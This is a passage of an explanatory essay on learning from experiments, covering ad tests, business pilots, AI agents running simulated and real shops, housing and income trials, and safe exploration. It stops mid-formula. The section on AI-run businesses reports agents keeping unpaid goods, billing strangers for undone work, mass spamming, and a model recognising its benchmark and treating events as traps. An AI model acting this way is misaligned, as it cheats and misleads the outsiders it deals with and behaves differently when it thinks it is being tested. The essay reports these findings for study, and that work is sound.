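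Their example is a retailer whose customers spend an average of $7 over two weeks, with a standard deviation of $75, because most buy nothing and a few spend hundreds. The campaign costs 14 cents per person, and half of every extra dollar in sales is profit. It breaks even if it raises sales by 28 cents per person, and earns a 25% return if it raises them by 35 cents.

By Lehr's rule, detecting the 35 cents takes 16 × 75² / 0.35², or about 735,000 people per group. But that would only show that the ads had some effect. Telling a 25% return from breaking even means detecting a difference of 7 cents, which takes 18.4 million people per group. Showing ads to one group of that size would cost $2.6 million, and the campaign would earn about $640,000 if it worked as hoped. The two groups together would need about 37 million people, which is more customers than many retailers have.

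Advertisers aim their ads at likely buyers, who would have bought more in any case, so comparing people who saw the ads with people who didn't is not a reliable substitute for an experiment. Even a tiny difference in what the two groups would have spent without the ads can hide a true effect of a few cents.

Adding users to a test reduces noise, but a short test can still miss a slow effect. A search engine that shows more ads earns more straight away, but over the following months its users may find the ads less helpful and learn to ignore them. In a made-up example, 10% more ads might reduce clicks per ad by 4% at first, raising revenue by 5.6% (1.10 × 0.96 = 1.056). If users then gradually became 8% less likely to click, revenue would end up 2.8% below where it started. A one-week test would favour the extra ads, and adding users would make the company more confident in the wrong answer.

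*Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), by Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, describes how Google measured such learning. Google showed different numbers of ads to two groups of users for a long period, then gave both groups the same pages. Any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from what they had learned earlier. The results persuaded Google to halve the number of ads on mobile searches. This lowered revenue in the short run, but the researchers estimated that it would raise revenue in the long run because users would pay more attention to the remaining ads. Finding this out took months, even on one of the busiest websites in the world.

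### Decisions a company makes once

A company can't test a merger on half its customers. It sees a single result years later, after recessions, new competitors and changes of management have also affected that result. It never finds out how it would have done without the merger.

One result is weak evidence of whether a decision was good. If good mergers succeed 60% of the time and bad ones 40%, a director who thought a merger equally likely to be good or bad should raise the chance that it was a good decision from 50% to only 60% after it succeeds. To tell apart two chief executives whose mergers succeed at these rates, investors would need to watch about 96 mergers by each.

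Learning from famous successes makes this worse. A founder who risked the whole company on one product and succeeded may write a bestseller about it, but founders who took the same risk and failed rarely get their accounts published.

Some decisions are one-off only because nobody tests them. Ron Johnson, who had built up Apple's shops, became chief executive of the department store chain J.C. Penney in 2011 and soon abolished most of its coupons and sale events. Thomke and Manzi point out in *The Discipline of Business Experimentation* (2014) that the company hadn't tested the plan first. Sales fell by about a quarter in 2012, and the board dismissed Johnson after 17 months. He had changed the brands and the layout of the shops at the same time, so even this outcome doesn't show how much of the damage came from the prices. Executives at a rival chain, Kohl's, disagreed about how opening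 an hour later on most days to save money would affect sales. The company tried the new hours in 100 shops and found no meaningful drop.

A trial like this, on a small part of the business, is called a pilot, and it can be very valuable. For example, building a factory that costs $100 million and has a one-in-five chance of being worth $400 million, but is otherwise worth nothing, loses $20 million on average. Suppose the company first runs a $5 million pilot that passes 90% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, and builds only if the project passes. It then builds the factory in 34% of cases and makes an average profit of $33 million after paying for the pilot.

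Investors in new companies use the same reasoning when they provide money in stages. They give a founder enough to build a first version of a product, and more only if customers want it. This helps if early results predict later ones. A company that needs ten years of research before its first sale can't offer much evidence during that time.

Mergers are hard to test on a small scale, though two companies can start with a joint project. When a decision is hard to test, managers can look at how similar decisions turned out at other companies. About half of new American businesses close within five years, so a founder who feels 90% sure of surviving that long needs a good reason for that confidence. Other companies' records provide many more cases than one company has, but someone has to judge which companies are similar enough to compare.

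### A simulated vending machine

An AI system that could practise in a realistic simulated company would avoid most of these limits. Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, has built a simple simulation of this kind. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) found that the better models of the time ran a simulated vending machine at a profit on most attempts. But every model had some attempts that went wrong when it forgot orders or misread delivery dates, and it rarely recovered.

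In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It finds suppliers, bargains by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the location. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. Sales depend on the price, season, weather and day of the week. A model writes 60 to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in one run. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a simulated year costs $600 to $1,000. That is cheap for a year of business experience, but about 100,000 times the price of one AlphaZero practice game.

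In September GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 over five runs. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report from November, puts Gemini 4 Carbon ahead with $16,484. Both are far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs has estimated a good strategy would earn. Five runs are too few to separate models of similar ability. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 finished $245 apart, with margins of error of $2,094 and $1,181.

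Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on general tests, came twelfth, with $9,628. It recognised the test and recalled from the published paper that each product had a reference price, a base level of sales and a fixed response to price changes. When a supplier went bankrupt or a customer complained, it treated the event as a possible trap. It placed small orders, missed the bulk discounts and paid 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs says this caution explains only part of its poor result.

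Other models did well partly by cheating their suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, which averaged $14,428, kept goods it hadn't paid for. In a real business, suppliers would stop delivering or sue. If the simulator leaves out such consequences, practising in it will teach a model to cheat.

### Real shops run by AI

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes one of the earliest real tests, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over chat. When an employee offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15 online, the model only said it would keep the request in mind. Anthropic's December 2025 update to *Project Vend* reports that employees had talked the model into selling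 tungsten cubes far below cost, and that the shop had lost money.

By then newer models and better tools had made the shop profitable, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. But its customers were still Anthropic's own employees. When reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* got a similar machine, they persuaded the AI to give away all its stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

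In April 2026 Andon Labs put Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm, with human baristas and a budget of $21,000. The model arranged electricity, permits and staff competently. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and tinned tomatoes that nothing on the menu used, apparently because earlier orders had dropped out of its context window. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reported on 12 May that the café had taken $5,700 and spent over $16,000, and predicted that it would fail. Three days later, PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). A month of accounts, with heavy start-up costs, was too little to show which article was right. According to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, Gemini eventually lost $6,000, and Andon Labs handed the café to a GPT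 model.

Andon Labs also has an AI-run shop in San Francisco. In August its AI manager, Luna, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had forgotten the attendance rule it had written. A visitor to the shop in September found no customers.

Trials like these can harm people who never agreed to take part. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) objects that the café's AI wasted the time of suppliers and the police. It sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" whenever it made a mistake, and the police had to return a faulty diagram. Willison wants a person to approve any action that affects outsiders. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gives stronger grounds for requiring approval. Seven models each got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible.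 In 72 hours they earned nothing and sent 2,797 spam emails. One billed strangers $12,431 for work it hadn't done.

The latest test had stricter rules. On 30 November Andon Labs let three models start five businesses each, with $1,000 per business and a ban on contacting strangers. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists the results of all fifteen, which included a service for same-day funeral programmes. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, gives the revenue:

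| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18–254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95–503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130–311 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. It bought little advertising and turned customers away by reading the 24-hour delivery rule too literally. Fable sold far more but spent heavily on ads. Of the people who clicked on them, 1.7% bought something, compared with about 4% for businesses run by people. The losses exclude the cost of running the models.

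The ranking could easily be luck. Astra's lead over Fable was $113 per business, with a standard error of about $88. If results kept varying this much, Andon Labs would need about 24 businesses per model to detect such a difference reliably. The test was also too short. Most new businesses lose money in their first three days whoever runs them, and Fable's advertising might have paid off in a longer test, much as Google's longer study favoured fewer ads.

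AI models can therefore make thousands of dollars in a simulated shop while losing money in real ones, but the difference doesn't measure only the effect of moving from simulation to the real world. The simulated model gets a working vending machine, passing customers and a whole year, while these fifteen businesses had 77 hours to find both a product and buyers.

A fairer comparison would run the same business in both settings. ZenML reports that Andon Labs has begun to copy its real shops into simulation, so that several models can be tested in the same situation. Anthropic's *Project Deal* ran four versions at once of a market in which AI agents traded employees' belongings, and exchanged the goods in only one of them. Copies like these make a business trial repeatable, which is impossible with the real café. But when a model in the simulation charges a price that the real shop never tried,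 the program must estimate which customers would still have bought coffee.

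## Public policy: slow results and only one history

A government can often try a policy on part of the population. But even an excellent trial can take decades to produce results, because the people in it have to live through the effects. And some policies apply to a whole country at once, which leaves no group without the policy for comparison.

### Moving to Opportunity

In 1994 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development began an experiment called Moving to Opportunity to find out whether poor families do better in less poor neighbourhoods. The department offered help with moving by lottery, because families who manage to move on their own may also have more savings or better health than families who stay, so comparing the two groups wouldn't show whether the neighbourhood made the difference. By 1998 the experiment had enrolled 4,604 families with children in Baltimore, Boston,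 Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. All of them lived in public or subsidised housing in areas where at least 40% of people were poor.

One group received counselling and a voucher towards the rent of a private home. For the first year, they could use the voucher only in areas where fewer than 10% of people were poor. A second group received an ordinary voucher without this restriction. The control group received no voucher but could stay in public housing.

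In the early results, adults who moved became healthier and happier, but neither they nor their teenage children earned more, and some researchers concluded that neighbourhoods matter little for economic success. About twenty years after the experiment began, *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (Chetty, Hendren and Katz, 2016) used tax records to study the children who had been under 13 at the time of the lottery. In their mid-twenties, those whose families had been offered the restricted voucher earned $1,624 a year more than the control group.

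Only 48% of these families had used the voucher. If an unused voucher changed nothing, the effect on the children who moved must have been about twice as large, since $1,624 / 0.48 = $3,383. The paper's more exact figure is $3,477, or 31% of the control group's average income of $11,270. Unused vouchers also made the experiment less sensitive. When half of a group doesn't take the treatment, the average difference halves, and by Lehr's rule researchers need four times as many families to detect it.

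Children who were 13 to 18 at the time of the lottery gained nothing, and if anything their incomes were slightly lower. Chetty and colleagues suggest that moving to a very different area disrupts a child's life, and that only the younger children spent enough years there to make up for it. The experiment can't prove this, because the children who moved youngest also spent the longest in the new neighbourhoods.

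Chetty and colleagues also find no effect on children's earnings when they use data only up to 2008 and don't separate the children by age, so the earlier researchers had not been careless. The younger group were eight years old on average at the time of the lottery, and most were only just reaching the job market by then. Including ten times as many families would have made the estimates more precise, but researchers would still have had to wait for the children to grow up.

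There are good reasons to believe the effect on young children is real, even though researchers who search through enough subgroups will find an effect in one of them by luck. The three economists had decided to compare age groups before they looked, because a study of more than five million families had suggested that younger children gain more from moving. The estimated effect was also positive in all five cities, and a test that accounted for the number of subgroups put the probability of getting such results by chance below 1%.

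They estimate that moving a child at the age of eight raises lifetime earnings by about $302,000. If the gains last, the extra taxes alone will cover the added cost of the restricted voucher over public housing. A government that had judged the vouchers by parents' earnings in the first ten years would have abandoned a programme that probably pays for itself.

The next round of experiments tested how to get more families to move. *Creating Moves to Opportunity* (2024), by Bergman, Chetty and colleagues, reports that information, money and personal help with the housing search raised the share of voucher holders who moved to promising areas from 15% to 53%. A second trial showed that most of the effect came from the personal help. These results came fairly quickly because the researchers measured where families moved, as a surrogate for what their children will earn. If researchers had to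 wait for the children's earnings each time, three rounds of improvements would take about sixty years.

### Guaranteed income

Paying people a regular income with no conditions is easier to test because some effects appear within months. From November 2020 to October 2023, the American non-profit OpenResearch paid $1,000 a month to 1,000 people chosen at random and $50 a month to a control group of 2,000, according to University of Chicago Urban Labs. The recipients lived in Illinois and Texas, were 21 to 40 years old and had household incomes at most three times the poverty line. The payments alone came to about $40 million.

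CBPP's *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School* reports that recipients in their twenties worked just under two hours a week less than the control group and spent most of that time on education. The study detected no effect on employment among those aged 30 to 40. Stress and food insecurity fell in the first year, but according to the study's report, quoted in Futurism, these gains faded in the second and third years. A one-year trial would have made the money look more effective than it was. It could also have missed the benefit of the extra education, which may take many more years to show up in earnings.

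People who know their payments will stop after three years have good reason to keep a job that they might leave if the income were guaranteed for life. A national scheme would also need higher taxes or cuts elsewhere, and it might raise rents or wages. A thousand recipients spread across two states are too few to have any such effect. The trial also began during the Covid-19 pandemic. Both groups lived through it, so the comparison is fair, but the same money might have done more or less good in an ordinary year.

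Ontario began a larger experiment in 2017, with 4,000 low-income people and a budget of 150 million Canadian dollars for three years. *Ontario is canceling its basic income experiment* (Frazee, 2018) reports that single people received about US$13,000 a year and couples US$19,000. A new provincial government, elected in June 2018, cancelled the project within weeks, before it had produced any results. When journalists asked the minister responsible how she knew it wasn't working, she pointed to its cost (HuffPost Canada, 2018).

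The evaluation stopped that July and the payments in March 2019. Researchers at McMaster University (2024) later tried to save some of the information by surveying and interviewing recipients. Recipients' memories are useful, but they can't replace a comparison with similar people who received nothing. An article in The Conversation argues that little was lost, because the sample was distorted, many participants didn't return their questionnaires and the project was testing too many ideas at once. These are serious faults, though they don't support the minister's claim that basic income was failing.

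Long trials are especially vulnerable to political change. Suppose each election has a one-in-three chance of bringing in a government that would cancel a trial. A trial that has to survive five elections in twenty years then has only a 13% chance of finishing. Moving to Opportunity was better protected because the families had already moved, and the tax authorities record everybody's income, so nobody had to keep a survey going for two decades.

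### One economy and no control group

A central bank can't test the effect of a lower interest rate by offering it to a random half of the country's banks. Those banks would soon be lending to customers of the other half, and prices would change for everyone. Other trials are possible but unethical, such as keeping a random group of children out of school to measure the value of schooling.

Past records are a poor substitute for a trial. Central banks raise interest rates when they expect prices to rise faster, so high rates and high inflation often occur together. A program that looked only for patterns might wrongly identify higher rates as a cause of inflation.

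A program that learned by setting a country's interest rates would learn slowly. The US Federal Reserve normally decides on rates eight times a year, and each change can take a year or more to have its full effect. At that pace, the program would make 80 decisions in a decade, and their effects would overlap. Recessions, the most important cases, are much rarer. The United States had only twelve between 1948 and 2020, and their causes differed so much that economists can hardly treat them as twelve runs of one experiment.

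Sometimes an accident or an unrelated decision divides people almost as well as a lottery would, which economists call a natural experiment. Chicago demolished some of its public housing blocks and left others nearby standing, so families had to move for reasons that had little to do with their own plans. Chyn (2018), in *Moved to Opportunity*, compared children from the two kinds of block and found that those who had to leave were more likely to have jobs as young adults and earned more. This supports the result from the housing vouchers and extends it to families who hadn't volunteered to move.

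Interest rates provide natural experiments too. Denmark keeps its currency close to the euro, so its rates largely follow those of the European Central Bank, which sets them for other countries. A rise that Denmark didn't need gives some idea of the effect of interest rates alone. But Denmark trades heavily with those other countries, so whatever led the European Central Bank to act has often affected Denmark as well.

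### Building a comparison from other places

If no single region is similar enough to serve as a control group, a weighted mixture of several may be. This is the synthetic control method. Suppose a region introduces a wage subsidy at the start of year 4, and researchers want to know how it changed unemployment. They look for the mixture of other regions that best matches its unemployment in the years before the subsidy:

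| Year | Region A | Region B | 60% A + 40% B | Region with the subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 6.0% | 8.0% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 7.0% | 6.0% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| 4 | 7.0% | 8.0% | 7.4% | 6.4% |

Unemployment in the region fell by 0.2 points, to 6.4%, after the subsidy began. The mixture suggests that it would otherwise have risen to 7.4%, so the subsidy's estimated effect is a reduction of one percentage point, which is larger than the observed drop.

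To see whether chance could explain a gap like this, researchers repeat the calculation for each of the other regions as if it had introduced the subsidy. If the real gap is the largest of 20, the result would arise by chance about one time in 20. With only the three regions in the table, even the largest gap would be weak evidence of an effect.

*Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2010) applied the method to a tobacco law that California passed in 1988. The synthetic California was a mixture of Utah, Nevada, Montana, Colorado and Connecticut. By 2000, Californians were buying about 26 fewer packs of cigarettes a year per person than the mixture predicted. Of the 39 states tested this way, California had the largest gap after the law relative to its gap before it.

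The method fails if something else happens to the region at the same time, or if the policy also affects the places in the mixture. That rules it out for many of the largest decisions. A change in American interest rates affects borrowing all over the world, so researchers have no unaffected group of countries from which to build a synthetic United States.

With enough data, researchers can build a comparison for each person instead of each region. *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026) used the tax records of all American adults from 1999 to 2025 to predict what people on job training courses would have earned without the training. The researchers checked the method against 37 randomized trials, and its estimates closely matched the trials' results. The typical error was about as large as the trials' own and 60% smaller than that of older statistical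 methods.

They could then estimate the effects of courses in places and years where nobody had run a trial. Using existing records saved them years of waiting, but without the 37 trials nobody could have known how far to trust the method. The method also requires millions of similar workers who didn't take a course.

### The Lucas critique

Even a perfect description of how people behaved in the past may not show what they will do under a new policy, because they adapt to it. The economist Robert Lucas made this objection to the economic models of the 1970s, and it is now called the Lucas critique.

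His best-known target was the belief that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Suppose that unemployment depends on how far inflation exceeds what people expected:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

If people expect inflation of 2% and it turns out to be 4%, unemployment falls from 5% to 4%. Employers hire more staff because their prices have risen but the wages they agreed earlier have not. A government that saw this happen several times might decide to keep inflation at 4% permanently. But workers would soon expect 4% and ask for higher wages. The term in brackets would fall to zero and unemployment would return to 5%, with inflation now twice as high.

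AlphaZero's opponent also kept adapting, but AlphaZero could play thousands of new games within seconds of each change. When a government changes its policy, some of its old data becomes useless, and collecting enough new data to replace it may take years.

### Tax rules for simulated workers

If people adapt to a policy, a useful simulator has to include people who adapt. The AI Economist, a project of the software company Salesforce, is based on this idea. In the version that Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) describe in *The AI Economist*, four or ten simulated workers collect wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money. They use reinforcement learning to learn how to earn as much as possible after tax for as little work as possible. A simulated government, which learns at the same time, sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of every simulated year and shares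 the revenue equally among the workers.

Training the workers and the government at the same time is unstable, because each changes the problem the other is trying to solve. The researchers first trained the workers with no taxes, then with random ones, before the government began to learn in earnest. Training used a billion samples in total, which amounts to a million simulated decades of tax policy if each sample is one time step.

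The researchers compared the result with the Saez tax, a formula economists use to calculate the best tax rates under simplified conditions. They scored each system by multiplying the economy's total output by a measure of income equality. The learned taxes scored 12% higher than the Saez tax with four workers and 8.6% higher with ten. In a much simpler economy, where the formula is known to be right, the program's taxes were almost the same as the formula's.

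The simulation also showed how past data can mislead. The Saez formula needs to know how strongly incomes respond to taxes, which economists express as an elasticity, e:

income = (income without tax) × (1 − tax rate)ᵉ

An ordinary statistical analysis of the simulated workers gave an elasticity of about 0.87, meaning a 50% tax would reduce income by 45%. But the formula worked best with an elasticity of around 3, which would correspond to an 88% reduction under the same tax. Much of the mismatch arose because the analysis treats workers as independent. When a high tax led the best builder to build less, that worker also bought less wood and stone, so the poorer workers who sold those materials lost income.

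Zheng and colleagues write that their method doesn't suffer from the Lucas critique, since the simulated workers adapt to every tax. This is true of the responses the simulator allows. Workers learned to pay less tax by earning a lot in one year and little in the next, which nobody had programmed them to do. But they couldn't emigrate, retire early, hide income or vote the government out. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the method's advantage over the Saez tax depends on the absence of such behaviour and on the choice of welfare measure.

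In an earlier version of the project, *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) tested the taxes on real people. They paid Americans recruited online about $20 an hour to play a five-minute version of the game in groups of four. The team removed trading because none of the trading screens it designed was usable enough. Some players blocked others from the wood and stone or trapped them in corners. Over about 110 usable games, a tax schedule from the AI scored roughly the same as the Saez tax on output multiplied by equality. In the main simulations of that version, the AI's taxes had scored 16% higher.

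The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the human players faced a fixed schedule and different rules. But the advantage largely disappeared in a game that was still far simpler than an economy. The 2021 paper says that its results are not ready for use as real policy and that later simulators should be fitted to real data.

### Language models in place of people

The AI Economist simulated workers who wanted only money and rest. Language models are trained on a huge amount of what people say about their own lives, so they might better predict how people would respond to a policy. Researchers have tested this by asking models to imitate particular people and by asking them to predict the results of experiments.

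Using models to imitate people has worked badly. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, finances, opinions and other topics. They then ran 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes and compared each person's answers with the model's predictions. Accuracy is how close the prediction is to the person's answer, relative to the length of the answer scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model predicts 6, the accuracy is 83%.

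| What the answers were based on | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 62.9% | 0.001 |
| The model, told nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.080 |
| The model, told 14 facts such as age and income | 74.6% | 0.145 |
| The model, given the answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.197 |

Imitations based on hundreds of personal answers were only 0.2 points more accurate than those based on the 14 basic facts, a difference that could be chance. The imitations relied on stereotypes, varied too little and behaved more rationally than people do. Their average answer was typically 0.35 standard deviations away from the human average. Asking eight to ten real people would give about as good an estimate of that average.

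Predicting the outcome of an experiment may be easier, because the model only has to predict how the average changes. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 economics experiments, with much weaker results on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. *The AI interviewer* cites a test on 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. This is a serious weakness for policy. The housing vouchers helped young children but not teenagers, so the interaction with age was the most important finding.

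Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a small model on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. Its predictions for studies it hadn't seen were 26% closer to the real distribution of answers than the original model's.

However, a model may have memorized the results of famous experiments. To reduce this risk, *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) used only results that became public after each model's training data ended. The models were given the researchers' registered plans, but no internet access, and predicted the size of each effect. One question was how a pricing scheme would change the share of a shop's visitors who bought something.

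GPT-6 Astra answered 862 such questions from 21 papers. Its predictions missed the reported effect by a median of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect from the other papers. Five of the six models also estimated their uncertainty well. Their ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained between 75% and 83%, while those from GPT-5.1, the oldest model, contained only 65%.

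Astra's predictions had an average squared error of 0.0145 after adjusting for noise in the trials themselves. A trial with n people in each group has an average squared error of 2/n on the same scale, so a prediction, which takes minutes, was about as accurate as a trial with 138 people per group. Human forecasters are an imperfect alternative. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) found in *Forecasting Social Science* that people overestimate effects on average and that experts in a field do no better than others.

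Some errors are much larger than the average, and most of those come from a few papers. The sample also favours predictable studies. Only 1,459 of the 14,103 questions drawn from the plans passed every check, and the rest failed mostly because the papers didn't report a clearly matching result. Researchers who register plans also already have a fairly definite idea of what they will find.

None of this shows that models can predict effects twenty years ahead. Testing that would require trials that began twenty years ago and whose results no model has seen, and very few exist. For interest rates, no trials exist to check predictions against. A model could be well calibrated on housing vouchers and price offers and still be badly wrong about a new currency.

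Predictions can still help governments choose their trials. Vivalt suggests concentrating research on questions where models' predictions are uncertain and the answer could change a decision. Predictions can also make each trial more precise. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) uses a model to predict each participant's outcome, then measures how the treatment affects the difference between actual and predicted outcomes. If the predictions account for 30% of the variation, a trial that needed 1,000 people needs only 700. Bad predictions make the method less useful but don't bias its result, because a lottery still decides who gets the treatment.

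## Learning when a failed trial cannot be undone

A government can drop a failed housing scheme, and an online shop can restore its old payment page, but a surgeon can't repeat an operation on a patient who has died. Some irreversible trials also leave the learner unable to try again.

Suppose a learner faces 100 unknown actions, each with a 1% chance of permanent ruin. If it tries them all, it survives with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37. To have a 95% chance of surviving 44 million trials, the number of practice games AlphaZero played, it would have to keep the risk of each trial below about one in 860 million.

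A learner can't safely measure the risk of an irreversible failure by experience. By the rule of three, it takes 300 trials without a failure to show that the risk is probably no more than 1%. If the risk really is 1%, only one learner in twenty survives that long, and those that do have perfect safety records whether they were careful or lucky.

### What the standard guarantees assume

Regret, which measured the harm to patients in the earlier example of two treatments, is in general the reward a learner loses compared with the best strategy. If the best strategy earns 1 per step, a learner that has earned 9,900 after 10,000 steps has a regret of 100. Many learning methods have a proof that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, for example as its square root. At that rate, regret is 1,000 after a million steps, so the average loss per step has fallen from 1% to 0.1%, and early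 mistakes have little effect on the long-run average.

Such a proof fails if one early mistake can have permanent effects. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner can't tell in advance which is which. If the rewards are 1 and 0, a learner that chooses wrongly at the first step has a regret of 999,999 after a million steps, and nothing it learns can reduce it.

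Most proofs rule out irreversible failures by assumption. Some assume that the learner regularly returns to its starting point, as happens after every game of chess. Others assume that it can get from any situation to any other. Still others compare the learner only with the best it could do from its present position. By that standard, a driverless car that has crashed can still get a perfect score, because it is compared only with what a crashed car could do.

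*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tested reinforcement learning programs on tasks whose reversibility the researchers could adjust. As the tasks became less reversible, all the programs that had to learn without resets became more likely to get trapped, including those designed for safety. Programs with resets kept learning. Some of the trapped programs had learned to return to the start by themselves, which worked after small deviations but not when escape took more force than the machine had.

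### Agents that try everything

Even a much weaker guarantee than low regret can be dangerous. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents that don't have to make up for past mistakes. Such an agent only has to end up doing as well as possible from wherever it is, but it must do so in any world that a computer program could describe. Cohen and his co-authors prove that in a dangerous world, the agent will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it can no longer cause its own destruction. For a powerful agent, losing that ability would involve losing many others.

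Suppose the agent has tried something three times with poor results and never tries it again. In some possible world that matches everything the agent has seen so far, a fourth attempt would bring the highest possible reward forever. The agent would do badly in that world, so its guarantee would fail. The same reasoning applies after any number of failed attempts, so the agent has to keep trying everything. If some course of action has even a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the agent each time, one of the attempts eventually will.

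The proof assumes that the real world offers no way to get almost the maximum reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. It also sets no time limit, so destruction might take a billion years. No practical learner needs to succeed in every world that a program could describe. The theorem is a good reason to give up on guaranteeing such success, but it doesn't predict that every learning machine will destroy itself.

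People often leave a risky possibility untested. One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from a great enough height, and never found out. An agent that weighs the odds can make the same choice. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 per step, while a second action gives nothing at first but might give 1 per step from some unknown step onwards. At the start, trying the second action once raises the agent's expected reward from 0.5 to 0.5875. If a test at step 100 fails, the expected reward from testing again is below 0.46, less than the safe action's 0.5, so the agent stops testing. It will then miss the higher reward if that begins at step 5,000.

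### Exploring only where there is a way back

Beginner skiers avoid slopes that lead into a valley with no lift. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) turns this kind of caution into a rule. The learner may follow a plan only if, whenever it is called back, it could return home with at least a chosen probability.

The rule requires a single return plan that is likely to work given everything the learner doesn't know, not just the existence of a way back. Suppose a robot could drop into a pit with two exits, one leading home and the other to a cliff. A safe route exists, but a robot that doesn't know which exit to take has only an even chance of getting home.

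Moldovan and Abbeel tested their method on a simulated rover crossing a real 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater it couldn't leave. The table shows how much each version reduced its uncertainty (measured as entropy) about the terrain over 15,000 steps, and how long it took to plan each step.

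| Required chance of getting home | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |

The rover without a safety rule soon got stuck in a crater, so it learned the least. Among the rovers with a rule, the one held to a 70% chance of staying safe learned far more than the one held to 98%. But nobody would accept a 30% risk of stranding a real rover. Even 98% is a low standard for repeated use, because a helicopter with a 98% chance of landing safely after each flight has only a 13% chance of surviving 100 flights.

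The method needs some knowledge of places the learner hasn't visited. The simulated rover had a map made from orbit and could measure the ground ahead. If this information is wrong, the estimated chance of getting home is wrong too. Finding out whether any plan meets the rule can also take a long time, because the problem is NP-hard, a class for which nobody knows a fast general method. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter rule that is easier to check, so the learner sometimes refuses plans that are safe enough.

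*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes a later method that gives a similar guarantee with less computation. The method starts from a few places known to be safe and expands cautiously from them. Neither method helps with a decision that cannot be reversed, such as landing the rover.

### Pessimism about the unknown

An agent can also protect itself by assuming the worst about anything it hasn't tried. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that assigns a probability to each of many possible models of the world. It selects models from the most probable down until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold, β. It then picks the strategy with the best worst case among those models.

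Suppose the agent has three models and has to choose between a familiar action and a new one:

| Model | Probability | Reward from familiar action | Reward from new action |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Y | 37% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Z | 3% | 0.6 | 0 |

The new action's average reward is 0.84, so an ordinary agent would choose it. With β at 95%, the pessimistic agent would also choose it, because X and Y together cover 97% of its belief and the new action's lowest reward in either is 0.8. With β at 99%, the pessimistic agent has to include Z, where the new action's reward is 0, so it chooses the familiar action.

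Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't cause an event that has never happened before, even if its designers never thought of that event. This is because, for each such event, there is a model that matches the real world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation can rule this model out until the event happens. As long as the agent considers the model plausible, it will avoid the event.

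The risk that the agent causes the event is at most

(1 − β) / w

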